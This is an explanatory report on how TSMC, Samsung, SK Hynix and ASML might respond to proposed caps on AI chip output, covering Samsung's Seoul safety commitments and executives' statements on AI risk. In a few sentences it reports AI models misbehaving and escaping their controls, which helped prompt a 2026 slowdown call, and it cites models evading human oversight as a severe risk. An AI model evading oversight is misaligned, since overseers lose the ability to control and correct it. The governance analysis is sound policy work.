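# What TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML say about AI risk, regulation and limits on chip supply

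## What do these four companies make, and what would an output cap ask of them?

TSMC, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and ASML have few or no competitors in their parts of the AI chip industry. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures processors for other companies, including Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make the fast memory that sits next to those processors, and Samsung also manufactures processors. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon.

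Because so few companies do this work, several groups of researchers have proposed slowing or controlling the development of advanced AI by controlling the chips it uses. In *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, a Bloomberg report on ASML's October results, Jacob (2026) noted that misbehaving models at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted discussion of slowing or pausing frontier work. An international cap on chip output is one way governments could enforce such a slowdown. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to agree to it, and these companies would have to carry it out.

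### From lithography machine to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Making one depends first on ASML, the only company that builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These use light of very short wavelength to print the finest layers of a circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each machine is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. ASML sold only 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, Jacob reported, and aims to ship about 85 of its standard EUV model in 2027.

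Nobody could replace ASML soon. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting AI development, says even technologically advanced countries would need more than a decade to copy the AI chip supply chain. Its writers have a reason to stress how hard the chain is to copy. Still, no rival to ASML has appeared, even in a boom that has brought the company more orders than it can fill. ASML in turn depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

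The wafer goes through a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC took a record 72.5% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. These shares cover all contract-made chips, including cheap ones for household electronics, and they understate TSMC's share of accelerator production. Semafor's *Musk pressures chipmakers to speed up $25B factory* (2026) reports that TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

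Samsung and Intel are the nearest substitutes for TSMC, but neither could take over its volume quickly. The factory in *Semafor*'s headline is Terafab, a plant that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas with Intel. In October, ASML's finance chief was still trying to gauge its size, according to The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears*. TSMC cannot quickly move its own production out of Taiwan either. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that meeting American customers' needs from American plants would take a "very long time", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

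An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips packaged beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make HBM in quantity. Kim (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*, put Micron's share in the mid-teens, which leaves roughly 85% for the two Korean companies. HBM is one kind of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and the wider DRAM market is less concentrated. Samsung had 38% of that market in the third quarter, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

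Unlike a customer who lost ASML, a customer who lost SK Hynix could therefore turn to another supplier. Nvidia's chief executive said in June that all three memory makers had qualified to supply HBM4, the newest generation. But another supplier helps only if it has spare capacity, and Kim describes Micron's capacity as far behind the Korean firms'. CXMT is a more distant alternative. It has grown by selling ordinary memory to Chinese buyers, though a Counterpoint analyst quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) treats its arrival among the leading memory makers as a matter of time.

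The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and its HBM stacks into one unit. The leading method, CoWoS, belongs to TSMC. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative at comparable scale or yield. TSMC therefore works at two steps of the chain. Samsung does too, but it is a leading memory maker and only a distant second as a foundry.

### What an output cap is, and where it could bind

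An output cap is an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators, or how much total computing power in them, companies may make in a given period. A cap on the number of chips would let total computing power rise with each new design. It would also count Nvidia's leading chips and the best from China's Huawei equally, although Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, rated Nvidia's as five to eight times as powerful.

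The fullest published version comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Most of the eight are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Their scheme would run roughly as follows:

1. Authorities define a "high-performance AI chip" by its computing density, its memory bandwidth or its score on a standard benchmark.
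2. The producing countries or blocs (they name the US, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) coordinate through a treaty or a producers' alliance, and each allocates quotas to its own manufacturers.
3. A chipmaker needs a licence to produce above a set threshold. One that breaks its quota risks fines, the loss of its licence and a cut-off from essential inputs such as lithography tools.
4. Chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record, which national regulators and international inspectors check against factory output and shipments.

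The models for the output cap are the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled medicines, and OPEC, whose members coordinate oil output. The section on production controls gives no figure for the cap. The quotas would apply to chipmakers and not to ASML, whose role would be to refuse machines to any chipmaker that cheated.

Few other proposals go this far. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two and production tracking in six. (Koopmanschap worked on both papers.) The second plan with a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its notes would allow production to continue under monitoring, or ban all new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible.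 *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on that draft and would also track new chips into monitored data centres. "Plan A", a proposed US–China deal that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends, would require chip factories to register and accept inspection, and includes cap-and-trade only as a possibility for consumer chips. A company could accept monitoring of its chip production and still oppose a cap.

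An output cap has an effect only if it is below what the companies would otherwise make, and at present they make all they can. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found in May that chip manufacturing was becoming the tightest limit on the growth of AI computing, ahead of electricity. Feith cites an estimate of about 6.89 million B300-equivalents for US production in 2026. The B300 is an Nvidia accelerator, and the figure presumably counts chips that American firms design and TSMC makes. A cap at about that level would not close any production lines, but it would stop the growth that all four companies are now investing in.

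Governments could apply the limit at four places in the chain, and each company's duties would change with the place.

| Where the cap binds | ASML | TSMC | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine shipments | Deliver no more than an agreed number; turn away or delay orders | Plan new factories around a fixed supply of machines | The same, for processors and memory | The same, for memory |
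| Wafer starts | No direct duty; fewer orders later | Start only the accelerator wafers its licence allows; refuse customers beyond that; admit inspectors | The same, on a much smaller volume | No direct duty; lower HBM sales |
| HBM output | No direct duty | No direct duty; fewer stacks to package | Hold HBM under a quota; shift lines to ordinary memory | The same, with more of its business at stake |
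| Finished accelerators | No direct duty | Stop packaging at the quota; report every unit | Report HBM shipments; sell less of it | Report HBM shipments; sell less of it |

Limiting machine shipments would be a slow and imprecise way to cap chip output. ASML's advanced tools take more than a year from order to delivery, and machines already in place would keep working and get faster. ASML's current standard EUV model processes 230 wafers an hour, 44% more than an earlier model's 160, and The Korea Times reported that the company intends to ease its shortage partly by upgrading tools that customers already own. A limit on machines would have to cover upgrades as well. It would also affect buyers with no connection to AI, because the same tools print phone processors and ordinary memory.

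A wafer start is the point at which a factory begins to process a blank wafer. Inspectors would have few factories to visit, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 that matter for AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspection to confirm that a factory does not exceed a maximum number of chips. Inspectors would have difficulty telling accelerator wafers from the rest, because TSMC also uses its advanced processes to make chips for Apple's phones. That overlap would reduce TSMC's losses from a cap, because it could offer the freed capacity to makers of phones and laptops, though probably at lower prices than for AI chips.

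HBM goes mostly into accelerators, so a limit on it would disturb other industries less. Memory makers could also switch production lines from HBM to ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter of 2026 while HBM prices fell year on year, according to Herald Business, and in a market like that a company that switched would recover much of the lost income. On the other hand, accelerator designers could try to use less HBM per chip, and CXMT plans to make its own HBM.

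Counting finished accelerators directly measures what the cap limits, but it happens at the end of the supply chain and leaves all the upstream capacity intact. Companies could stockpile unpackaged processors and memory stacks, then package them if the agreement failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* raises a similar worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. These risks are a reason to limit chipmaking machines as well, even though that is a blunt measure.

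Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a complete halt to new chips is technically feasible, because so few factories, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers exist. Their paper expressly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, so it does not consider what the four companies and their governments want.

### Three things "regulation" can mean

When a chip executive praises or attacks regulation, the word can refer to three different policies, and they cost the company very different amounts.

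Rules on AI models, such as required tests before release, published accounts of severe risks and bans on certain uses, apply to whoever develops or deploys the models. TSMC and SK Hynix sell hardware, so these rules affect them mainly through their customers' orders. Samsung and ASML have more at stake, because Samsung develops its own models and ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI, of which it holds about 11%. Samsung also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises, in 2024.

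Export controls limit who may buy chips by forbidding sales to named countries or buyers, or by requiring licenses for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty version, the "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would restrict exports of the best AI chips to states that fail international safeguards. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* describes a US rule, since retired, that let most American trading partners each order chips equivalent to up to 50,000 H100s (an older Nvidia accelerator) until 2027 before stricter licensing applied. Although that rule set a number, it was not an output cap, because it limited each country's purchases and not TSMC's total output.

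The third kind of limit restricts how much companies make, and only this kind is an output cap. During a shortage, a chipmaker that export controls bar from selling to one country loses little, because it can sell the same wafers to the next customer in the queue. Under a production quota, it can't make up lost sales by selling to someone else. An executive could therefore consistently welcome safety rules for AI models, tolerate export controls and oppose a cap, so we can't infer that executive's view of quotas from a warm remark about "responsible AI".

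### How much a company's statement is worth

A chief executive can commit the company and is accountable for the result. At Samsung and SK Hynix, the group chairman matters more than the chief executive on the largest questions, because each company belongs to a family-controlled conglomerate with interests well beyond chips, and the chairman speaks for all of them. A trade body's members disagree with one another, so its statements tend towards what none of them objects to, and any member can later say that it held a different view.

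The audience matters as much. Investors want to hear about growth, legislators about jobs and national security, and the public about safety. Wei's remark to reporters after TSMC's shareholder meeting in June, quoted by The Standard, is typical: "We are doing our best to ensure TSMC does not become a bottleneck." The remark is good evidence that TSMC intends to expand under present rules, but we can infer little from it about how TSMC would respond if governments changed those rules, because nobody had asked him that. Statements to investors also come with a legal disclaimer. ASML's *Strategic report* classes its remarks on AI demand and its capacity plans as forward-looking, and warns readers not to place "undue reliance" on them. The statements to look for are those their audience would not welcome, such as an executive telling shareholders that the company could accept slower growth.

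A statement that commits a company to a loss or a constraint is better evidence of its intentions than one that doesn't. SK Hynix signed long-term supply agreements earlier than its rivals did. These contracts reserve a chipmaker's future output for a customer over several years. SK Hynix's agreements set price floors and ceilings, and Herald Business reports that they kept the company from profiting fully when memory prices rose. They are firmer evidence that SK Hynix means to keep producing than any speech about demand. An endorsement of "safe AI" that obliges a company to do nothing is weak evidence of its intentions.

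A company's silence about an output cap is very weak evidence of whether it would accept one. No government or international body has formally proposed a cap to any of the four companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues call on chipmakers to begin planning, but a general appeal in a white paper does not require an answer. An executive who would accept a cap would say nothing to avoid alarming shareholders, and one who would fight it would say nothing to avoid publicizing the idea.

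## What did Samsung promise in the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and what has it done?

Of the four companies, only Samsung has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced these voluntary commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers. Companies that signed agreed, among other things, to abandon an AI model if they could not make it safe enough. Samsung therefore accepted, at least on paper, that safety could be a reason not to make something. How much this tells us about a cap on chip output depends on what the commitments cover and what Samsung did after signing.

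### What the clauses require

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four of the text's eight numbered clauses matter most here.

Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of its models before it deploys them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

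Clause II commits the company to state in advance the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless remedied, and to monitor how close each model is to them. The company chooses the thresholds itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate", but it has to explain the choice and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The text doesn't list the severe risks. A separate statement by 27 countries and the EU at the same summit gave examples, such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or one that can evade human oversight (summarized in Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024).

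Clause III requires the company to explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model).

Clause IV requires each company to set out what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The company may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

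The other four clauses support these by committing signatories to keep investing in their ability to assess risk (V), assign staff and resources (VI), publish how they carry out the commitments (VII) and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking them (VIII). Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

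The commitments provide for no inspector or penalty, and each company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold. The halting rule applies only to thresholds set under clause II, so a company that sets none never has to halt.

### Samsung signed as a developer of AI models

Sixteen organizations signed at launch. The British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The government's own page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that it added more names on 7 February 2025. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* puts the total at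 20 and includes Nvidia. The other three newcomers are 01.AI, Magic and MiniMax, going by the index of signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML are not among the signatories. ASML's closest connection to the commitments is its stake in Mistral, which METR counts among the signatories that have published no safety framework.

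The signatories undertake to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, which explains why a memory maker or a machine builder would be absent. TSMC has no such models. Samsung does make AI models, though they are small compared with those of the companies around it on the list. Samsung's summary of its training data describes generative models for functions that run on its own devices, and excludes the AI that other companies supply for its products. A model that runs on a phone has to fit the phone's memory and battery, so it is far smaller than one that needs a data centre.

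The commitments may not apply to Samsung at all. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and their final paragraph restricts every reference to "AI models or systems" to frontier ones. Read strictly, they probably covered no product Samsung had in 2024 and would apply only if it built a frontier model. Samsung may still have meant to apply the same discipline to its best models, whatever their size, and the framework it later published does cover models that nobody would call frontier.

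No clause covers the chips that Samsung sells to others. The closest is clause I, under which companies consider "foreseeable use and misuse". Samsung can foresee that its high-bandwidth memory will end up in accelerators that train other companies' models, but the clause concerns only the use of the signatory's own models. The security measures in clause III protect model weights, and clause IV stops the development of a model. If an AI developer used accelerators with Samsung memory to train a model past its own threshold and released it anyway, the developer would have broken its promise, but Samsung could keep supplying that customer without breaking its own. The same applies to Nvidia, whose signature covers the models it develops but not its GPUs.

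Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's executive chairman, addressed the Seoul summit by video on its first day, as did the head of Naver, according to Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024). The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* reports that Lee said AI would reshape how people live and work, and that Samsung saw an opportunity to use it for good and had to do so responsibly. He added that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation."

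Lee speaks for the chip business as well as the AI team, but he didn't commit either to much. His published remarks contain no threshold, no promise to halt and no reference to chips. His own government co-hosted the event, and everyone expected warm words about responsibility. Samsung is one of three launch signatories, out of 16, without a supportive quotation in the British press release, but that means little because Lee had already spoken at the summit.

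### The pledge that Samsung cites instead

On 22 May, a day after the commitments, 14 companies announced a second document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, at a side event in Seoul. Samsung signed it, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and Cisco joined that August. The text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), part of a Japanese archive of diplomatic documents.

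The pledge is much softer. It sets no thresholds, contains no halting rule and doesn't require signatories to publish a framework. They promise internal policies for identifying risks, using test results in development and responding to safety incidents. They also promise to work on watermarks, support small companies and train young people. In one clause, the signatories "commit to sustaining our investment" in state-of-the-art AI, and in another they support government efforts to widen access to computing resources. A company could cite either clause to argue against a slowdown.

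The pledge does "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and its signatories say they will work in line with them. But this can't bind them to the commitments' halting rule, because some of them, such as Adobe and Salesforce, never signed the commitments.

SK Telecom, a mobile operator and sister company of SK Hynix, also signed only the pledge. SK Hynix signed neither document, and no SK company is among the 20 signatories of the commitments.

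Samsung signed both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the softer Seoul AI Business Pledge. In *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a web page updated in June 2026, Samsung says it joined the pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled it in February 2025, in part by announcing its AI Safety Framework at the Paris summit. The AI ethics chapter of its sustainability report (Samsung, 2026) gives the same account. Neither account names the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

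Yet the duty to publish a framework by the Paris summit comes from the commitments. The pledge contains neither the duty nor the deadline. Samsung's staff may have confused the two documents, which came out a day apart in the same city, or the company may prefer the easier standard. Nothing Samsung has published shows which explanation is right. The choice matters because Samsung's framework responds reasonably well to the pledge but poorly to the commitments.

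### What Samsung's framework contains

Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* opens with a sentence about consumer electronics and focuses throughout on on-device AI, covering privacy, reliability and protection against malicious attacks. Samsung organizes the work into two processes.

The first process governs data and models. Staff check training data for quality and privacy problems, document each dataset and model on standard "cards", and go through a checklist on fairness, transparency and accountability. The checklist's three headings come from Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles*, an older document on bias, accessibility and personal data.

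The second process is model testing. Samsung runs public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and compares the results with those of reference models. A red team, meaning staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, works in an isolated environment and reports to the developers. The developers then choose a remedy, and the evaluation team tests again. The framework's examples of remedies are retraining the model and "selecting a more safe model to deploy". The second remedy is the closest Samsung comes to a halting rule. It would keep one faulty model out of a product, but it doesn't cover the case where every available model is too dangerous.

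| Clause | What signatories promised | What Samsung has published |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Benchmarks, red-team attacks and a fairness checklist |
| II | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples | Nothing |
| III | Safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds | General remedies, such as retraining, with no threshold to measure them against |
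| IV | A procedure for crossing a threshold, and a halt if safeguards fail | Nothing beyond the choice of a safer model |
| V | Continued investment in risk assessment | A statement that it updates its processes as laws change |
| VI | Roles, responsibilities and resources | An AI Strategy Team and an AI Governance Council |
| VII | A public account of how it carries out the commitments | The framework and the ethics page, without test results |
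| VIII | What part outsiders play in assessing risks | Work with standards bodies and academics; an outside certificate for AI management in home appliances |

Samsung does best on clause VI. Its council brings together the AI strategy, research and compliance teams, and AI ethics training has been mandatory for all employees since 2024. According to the ethics page, the council reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive, but according to the sustainability report, published the same month, it reports them to a board committee. The board committee would be the stronger check because all of Samsung's independent directors sit on it.

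Samsung doesn't appear to have revised the framework since February 2025. In June 2026 the framework still described two processes and four components for "on-device products". The ethics page does list the generative AI risks that Samsung tests for, and one of them, "dangerous information", could include instructions for making a weapon. Samsung doesn't say what level of this risk would stop a release.

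### How outside reviewers treated it

Reviewers disagreed at first about whether Samsung's document belonged with those of other companies. In a footnote to a study of frontier safety policies, METR (2025) mentioned it as one of several "similar documents" that companies had published in response to the commitments. METR's index, however, lists twelve companies with published frontier policies and six signatories with none. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, noting only that Samsung "has published an on-device AI Safety Framework".

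The most detailed scoring of the frameworks does not include Samsung. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It lists the twelve companies as having fulfilled their commitment to publish and the same six as having failed to, and Samsung is in neither group.

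Samsung would probably finish near the bottom if it were scored. A framework scores zero on anything it doesn't mention, so Samsung would get nothing for thresholds or for a commitment to pause. Among the companies that were scored, Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Nvidia received 16%, and Naver, the other South Korean signatory, received 10%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found that many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Samsung has no risk threshold, but a typical signatory has only a vague one. Soon after the Paris deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the promise and that no company earned more than a B-.

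### What the signature is worth

Signing the commitments arguably showed some willingness to accept limits. Samsung could have signed only the pledge, as Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom did, though it is unclear whether anyone invited those four to sign the commitments. By signing, Samsung agreed that there could be a product it should not build, and that its home government should have a say in setting that limit. A cap on chip output rests on a similar principle. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt as a step towards international governance, but added that other regulation would have to accompany it. Samsung also published something on time, while seven signatories, including Nvidia, still had no framework a month after the deadline, according to METR's index at the time.

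There is a stronger case that Samsung gave up little by signing. The halting rule covers frontier models, and Samsung probably makes none and so lost no products or sales. Refusing might have hurt it more, since it is South Korea's most valuable company and its own government co-hosted the summit.

Samsung also earns more from its chip division, which the commitments don't cover, than from the division that makes phones and appliances, where the framework applies. In 2025 the chip division made an operating profit of 24.9 trillion won, compared with 12.9 trillion for phones and appliances. In the first quarter of 2026 the whole company made 57.2 trillion won, more than in all of 2025. Its chief executives describe an "explosive increase" in demand for chips because of AI, and a cap on chip output would limit Samsung's growth from that demand.

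Samsung's framework leaves out a threshold and a halting rule, and that omission is more revealing than the company's signature. Samsung has no frontier models, so including the two clauses would have placed almost no burden on it. Naver, which also signed both documents, published something that reviewers at least counted as a framework. Samsung may have left the clauses out through inattention, or because its lawyers disliked any written promise to stop. Either way, it used its wide discretion over how to meet a vague obligation to leave out the parts that could one day constrain it. Governments that want Samsung to observe an output cap would be wise to set the number themselves, name the products it covers and send inspectors.

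## What have the companies' leaders said about the dangers and pace of AI?

The leaders of TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML often talk about AI, mostly to investors and about how many chips it will need. They have said much less about the harm it could do. The main exception is Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK Hynix, who made safety part of a slogan in 2026. That September, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and chip shares fell. In their reported responses, all four chip companies talked about demand rather than whether they thought the danger was real.

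### Chey Tae-won's "speed, scale, safety"

On 28 April 2026, Chey lectured at South Korea's National Assembly on how the country should grow while the US and China compete over AI. He named three keys to success, which The Asia Business Daily's *Chey Tae-won* (2026) translated as "speed, scale, and security". The newspaper's report was mostly about speed and scale. Chey wanted South Korea to copy Nvidia's strategy and build quickly, "even if it's imperfect", to attract people and reach a minimum size. He said one gigawatt of AI data centres costs about $50 billion and the country's power stations could support another 50 gigawatts. On harm, he said only that South Korea must guard against negative effects AI may bring, which the report doesn't specify.

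Chey used the slogan again on 17 June at a forum in Seoul, this time clearly with "safety" as the third word. The "security" in the April version was probably a translator's choice. 경향신문 (2026), the daily newspaper that held the forum, introduced him in his other role as head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business lobby. The newspaper took him to mean that South Korea needs as much speed, scale and safety as it can get to survive the competition.

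Chey spoke at length about the danger of losing that competition. He calls AI data centres "intelligence factories", and he warned that a country without enough of them would have to depend on other countries' factories. He also said that AI would change even democracy and capitalism, so South Korea should catch up quickly, before its social problems grow. The AI developers who called for a slowdown three months later had a similar worry about the speed of change, but they wanted more time.

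Chey came closest to explaining what he means by safety on 17 July, in a public discussion with Kwon Seok-joon, a chip specialist at Sungkyunkwan University. 경향신문 published the main exchanges. Chey argued that South Korea can't beat the US on the quality of its models or China on their cost. He said it should instead sell AI to countries that find both powers threatening, and win them over by being safer and more trustworthy. Treating safety as a selling point gives a company some reason to take it seriously, since a seller who advertises safety has to provide at least some of it. But the plan depends on selling more AI, and it gives nobody a reason to make fewer chips.

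He also said that people who ask AI everything stop thinking for themselves and their abilities stop growing, which he called the "outsourcing of thought". This is a real concern, but very different from the severe risks in the commitments that Samsung signed.

In the published exchange, Chey calls today's AI 불안전 ("unsafe") and compares it to a four-year-old child, but he most likely meant that it is immature. The word 불완전, which differs by one syllable, means "incomplete", and two sentences later he speaks of "this AI that is not perfect". A week earlier in New York, he had made nearly the same comparison to explain that AI was not yet a finished product. We therefore shouldn't quote the line as an admission that AI is dangerous.

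Kwon raised the broader problem, saying that many experts, including the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, fear that AI is improving faster than laws and institutions can adapt. Chey didn't respond to this in the published exchange, but he had little chance to, because the moderator's next question was about the US and China. Chey later described a plan to create about ten AI agents, trained on his own data and values, that could read reports and give answers on his behalf. He added no caveat about losing control of AI agents, which suggests that he wasn't worried about it.

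Chey spoke about demand in New York on 10 July, when he was there for SK Hynix's listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange. 이 (2026), in *최태원 "AI가 반도체 사이클 바꿨다…AGI까지 수요 폭증*, reported his forecast that demand for memory would surge until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that models will need enormous amounts of further training before they reach AGI, and that new uses will keep appearing. As people use AI more, he reasoned, it produces more text, and the model has to hold more of its working notes (the "KV cache") in memory. He said better compression might slow this growth but wouldn't stop it.

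A week later he put numbers on the forecast. A measure of computer memory that stands at 26 this year would reach 400 by 2030, which he described as growth of more than twentyfold. (It is about fifteenfold.)

In this account, SK Hynix can count on rising sales until AGI arrives. Chey didn't say what else might happen before then, or what it would mean to live with such a system, except that people would need problem-solving and empathy more than knowledge. He also said that AI requires companies to decide and invest ten times faster than before. He was speaking to reporters on the day his company listed its shares, when nobody would expect him to dwell on danger. But speed was also the first word of his slogan when he spoke to lawmakers, to whom he wasn't selling shares.

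### What TSMC and ASML mean by "risk"

TSMC's *Risk Governance*, a web page for investors, lists "AI's Systemic Risks - Unforeseen Consequences & Evolving Threats" as one of the company's three top emerging risks, alongside scarce resources and geopolitical tension. The entry is about the AI that TSMC uses in its own offices and factories. TSMC warns that a biased or unreliable model might introduce manufacturing errors, attackers might steal designs, employees might misuse the tools, and regulators might impose penalties. To reduce these risks, it tests its models, restricts access to data, trains its staff and vets the companies that supply its AI. The entry doesn't discuss what other companies' models might do when run on TSMC's chips.

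Elsewhere on the same page, TSMC says it has no tolerance for, among other things, bribery, human rights abuses and "AI systems deployed without accountability, transparency, or requisite human oversight". It also says it will not take part in business activities that exceed its risk tolerance. The other items on the list concern TSMC's own conduct, so the AI systems are presumably its own too, and TSMC almost certainly doesn't mean that it would turn away a customer whose models escaped human control. Read literally, though, the two statements would require it to. A shareholder or a government could ask TSMC whether they apply to customers, and the answer would be more informative than anything TSMC has volunteered.

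On earnings calls, TSMC's executives talk about risks to sales and margins. In the prepared remarks in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), from 16 July, the uncertainties were component prices, the wider economy, exchange rates and the cost of running factories abroad. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, also discussed agentic AI, or systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He said data centres running agents need more general-purpose processors as well as accelerators, and that nearly all the companies designing those processors are TSMC's customers. The call for a slowdown two months later rested partly on cases of developers losing control of AI. Wei may have a view on that, but in his prepared remarks in July he discussed agents only as a source of orders.

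Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, spoke about AI at ITF World, a chip industry conference in Antwerp. Vels (2026) reported in *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* that he described a "major race" in which companies and whole nations are speeding up their investment. He didn't suggest that racing might itself be a problem. The limit he discussed was hardware, and he asked whether ASML would be the bottleneck. He then discussed ASML's use of AI to design its machines and detect defects, and its partnership with Mistral AI.

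In October coverage of ASML's earnings call, "risk" referred to a Chinese competitor. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) quotes Fouquet as saying the likelihood of major competition from China was "still pretty low". Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML's investors and their analysts mention interest rates, a shortage of electricity for data centres, and doubts about whether AI spending will pay off, none of which concerns what AI might do.

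### The September 2026 slowdown call

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of the most advanced models so that safety research and testing can catch up. 민 (2026), in *개발 늦추자는 AI 선두주자… 속내는 ‘사다리 걷어차기’인가*, attributes the call to two developments: AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and AI had escaped its controls in a series of cases. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

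Amodei was writing about how fast developers build models. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라*, mentions only one measure on chips, which is tighter control of advanced chip exports to China. A chipmaker could therefore have welcomed the call without accepting any limit on its total output.

Investors nevertheless feared that slower AI development would mean fewer data centres, and so lower sales of GPUs and high-bandwidth memory. On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, Samsung's shares fell 4.1%, SK Hynix's 6.4% and TSMC's 1.2%. In the US, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 5.9%, with Nvidia down 3.4% and the memory maker Micron down 5.3%. Much of the money AI developers saved through a slowdown would come out of their suppliers' revenue. 민 reports that OpenAI alone expects computing costs of about $750 billion by 2030, and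 the Financial Times had observed that a slowdown would lighten the developers' burden as well as make AI safer.

SK Hynix's shares fell about five times as far as TSMC's. That fits their businesses, because TSMC also makes phone chips, while SK Hynix makes little besides memory. But one day's price change is weak evidence, and the shares have moved further for other reasons. *TSMC se montre "prudent" à l'approche de 2027* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix shares each fell more than 10% in mid-October, when investors feared higher American interest rates.

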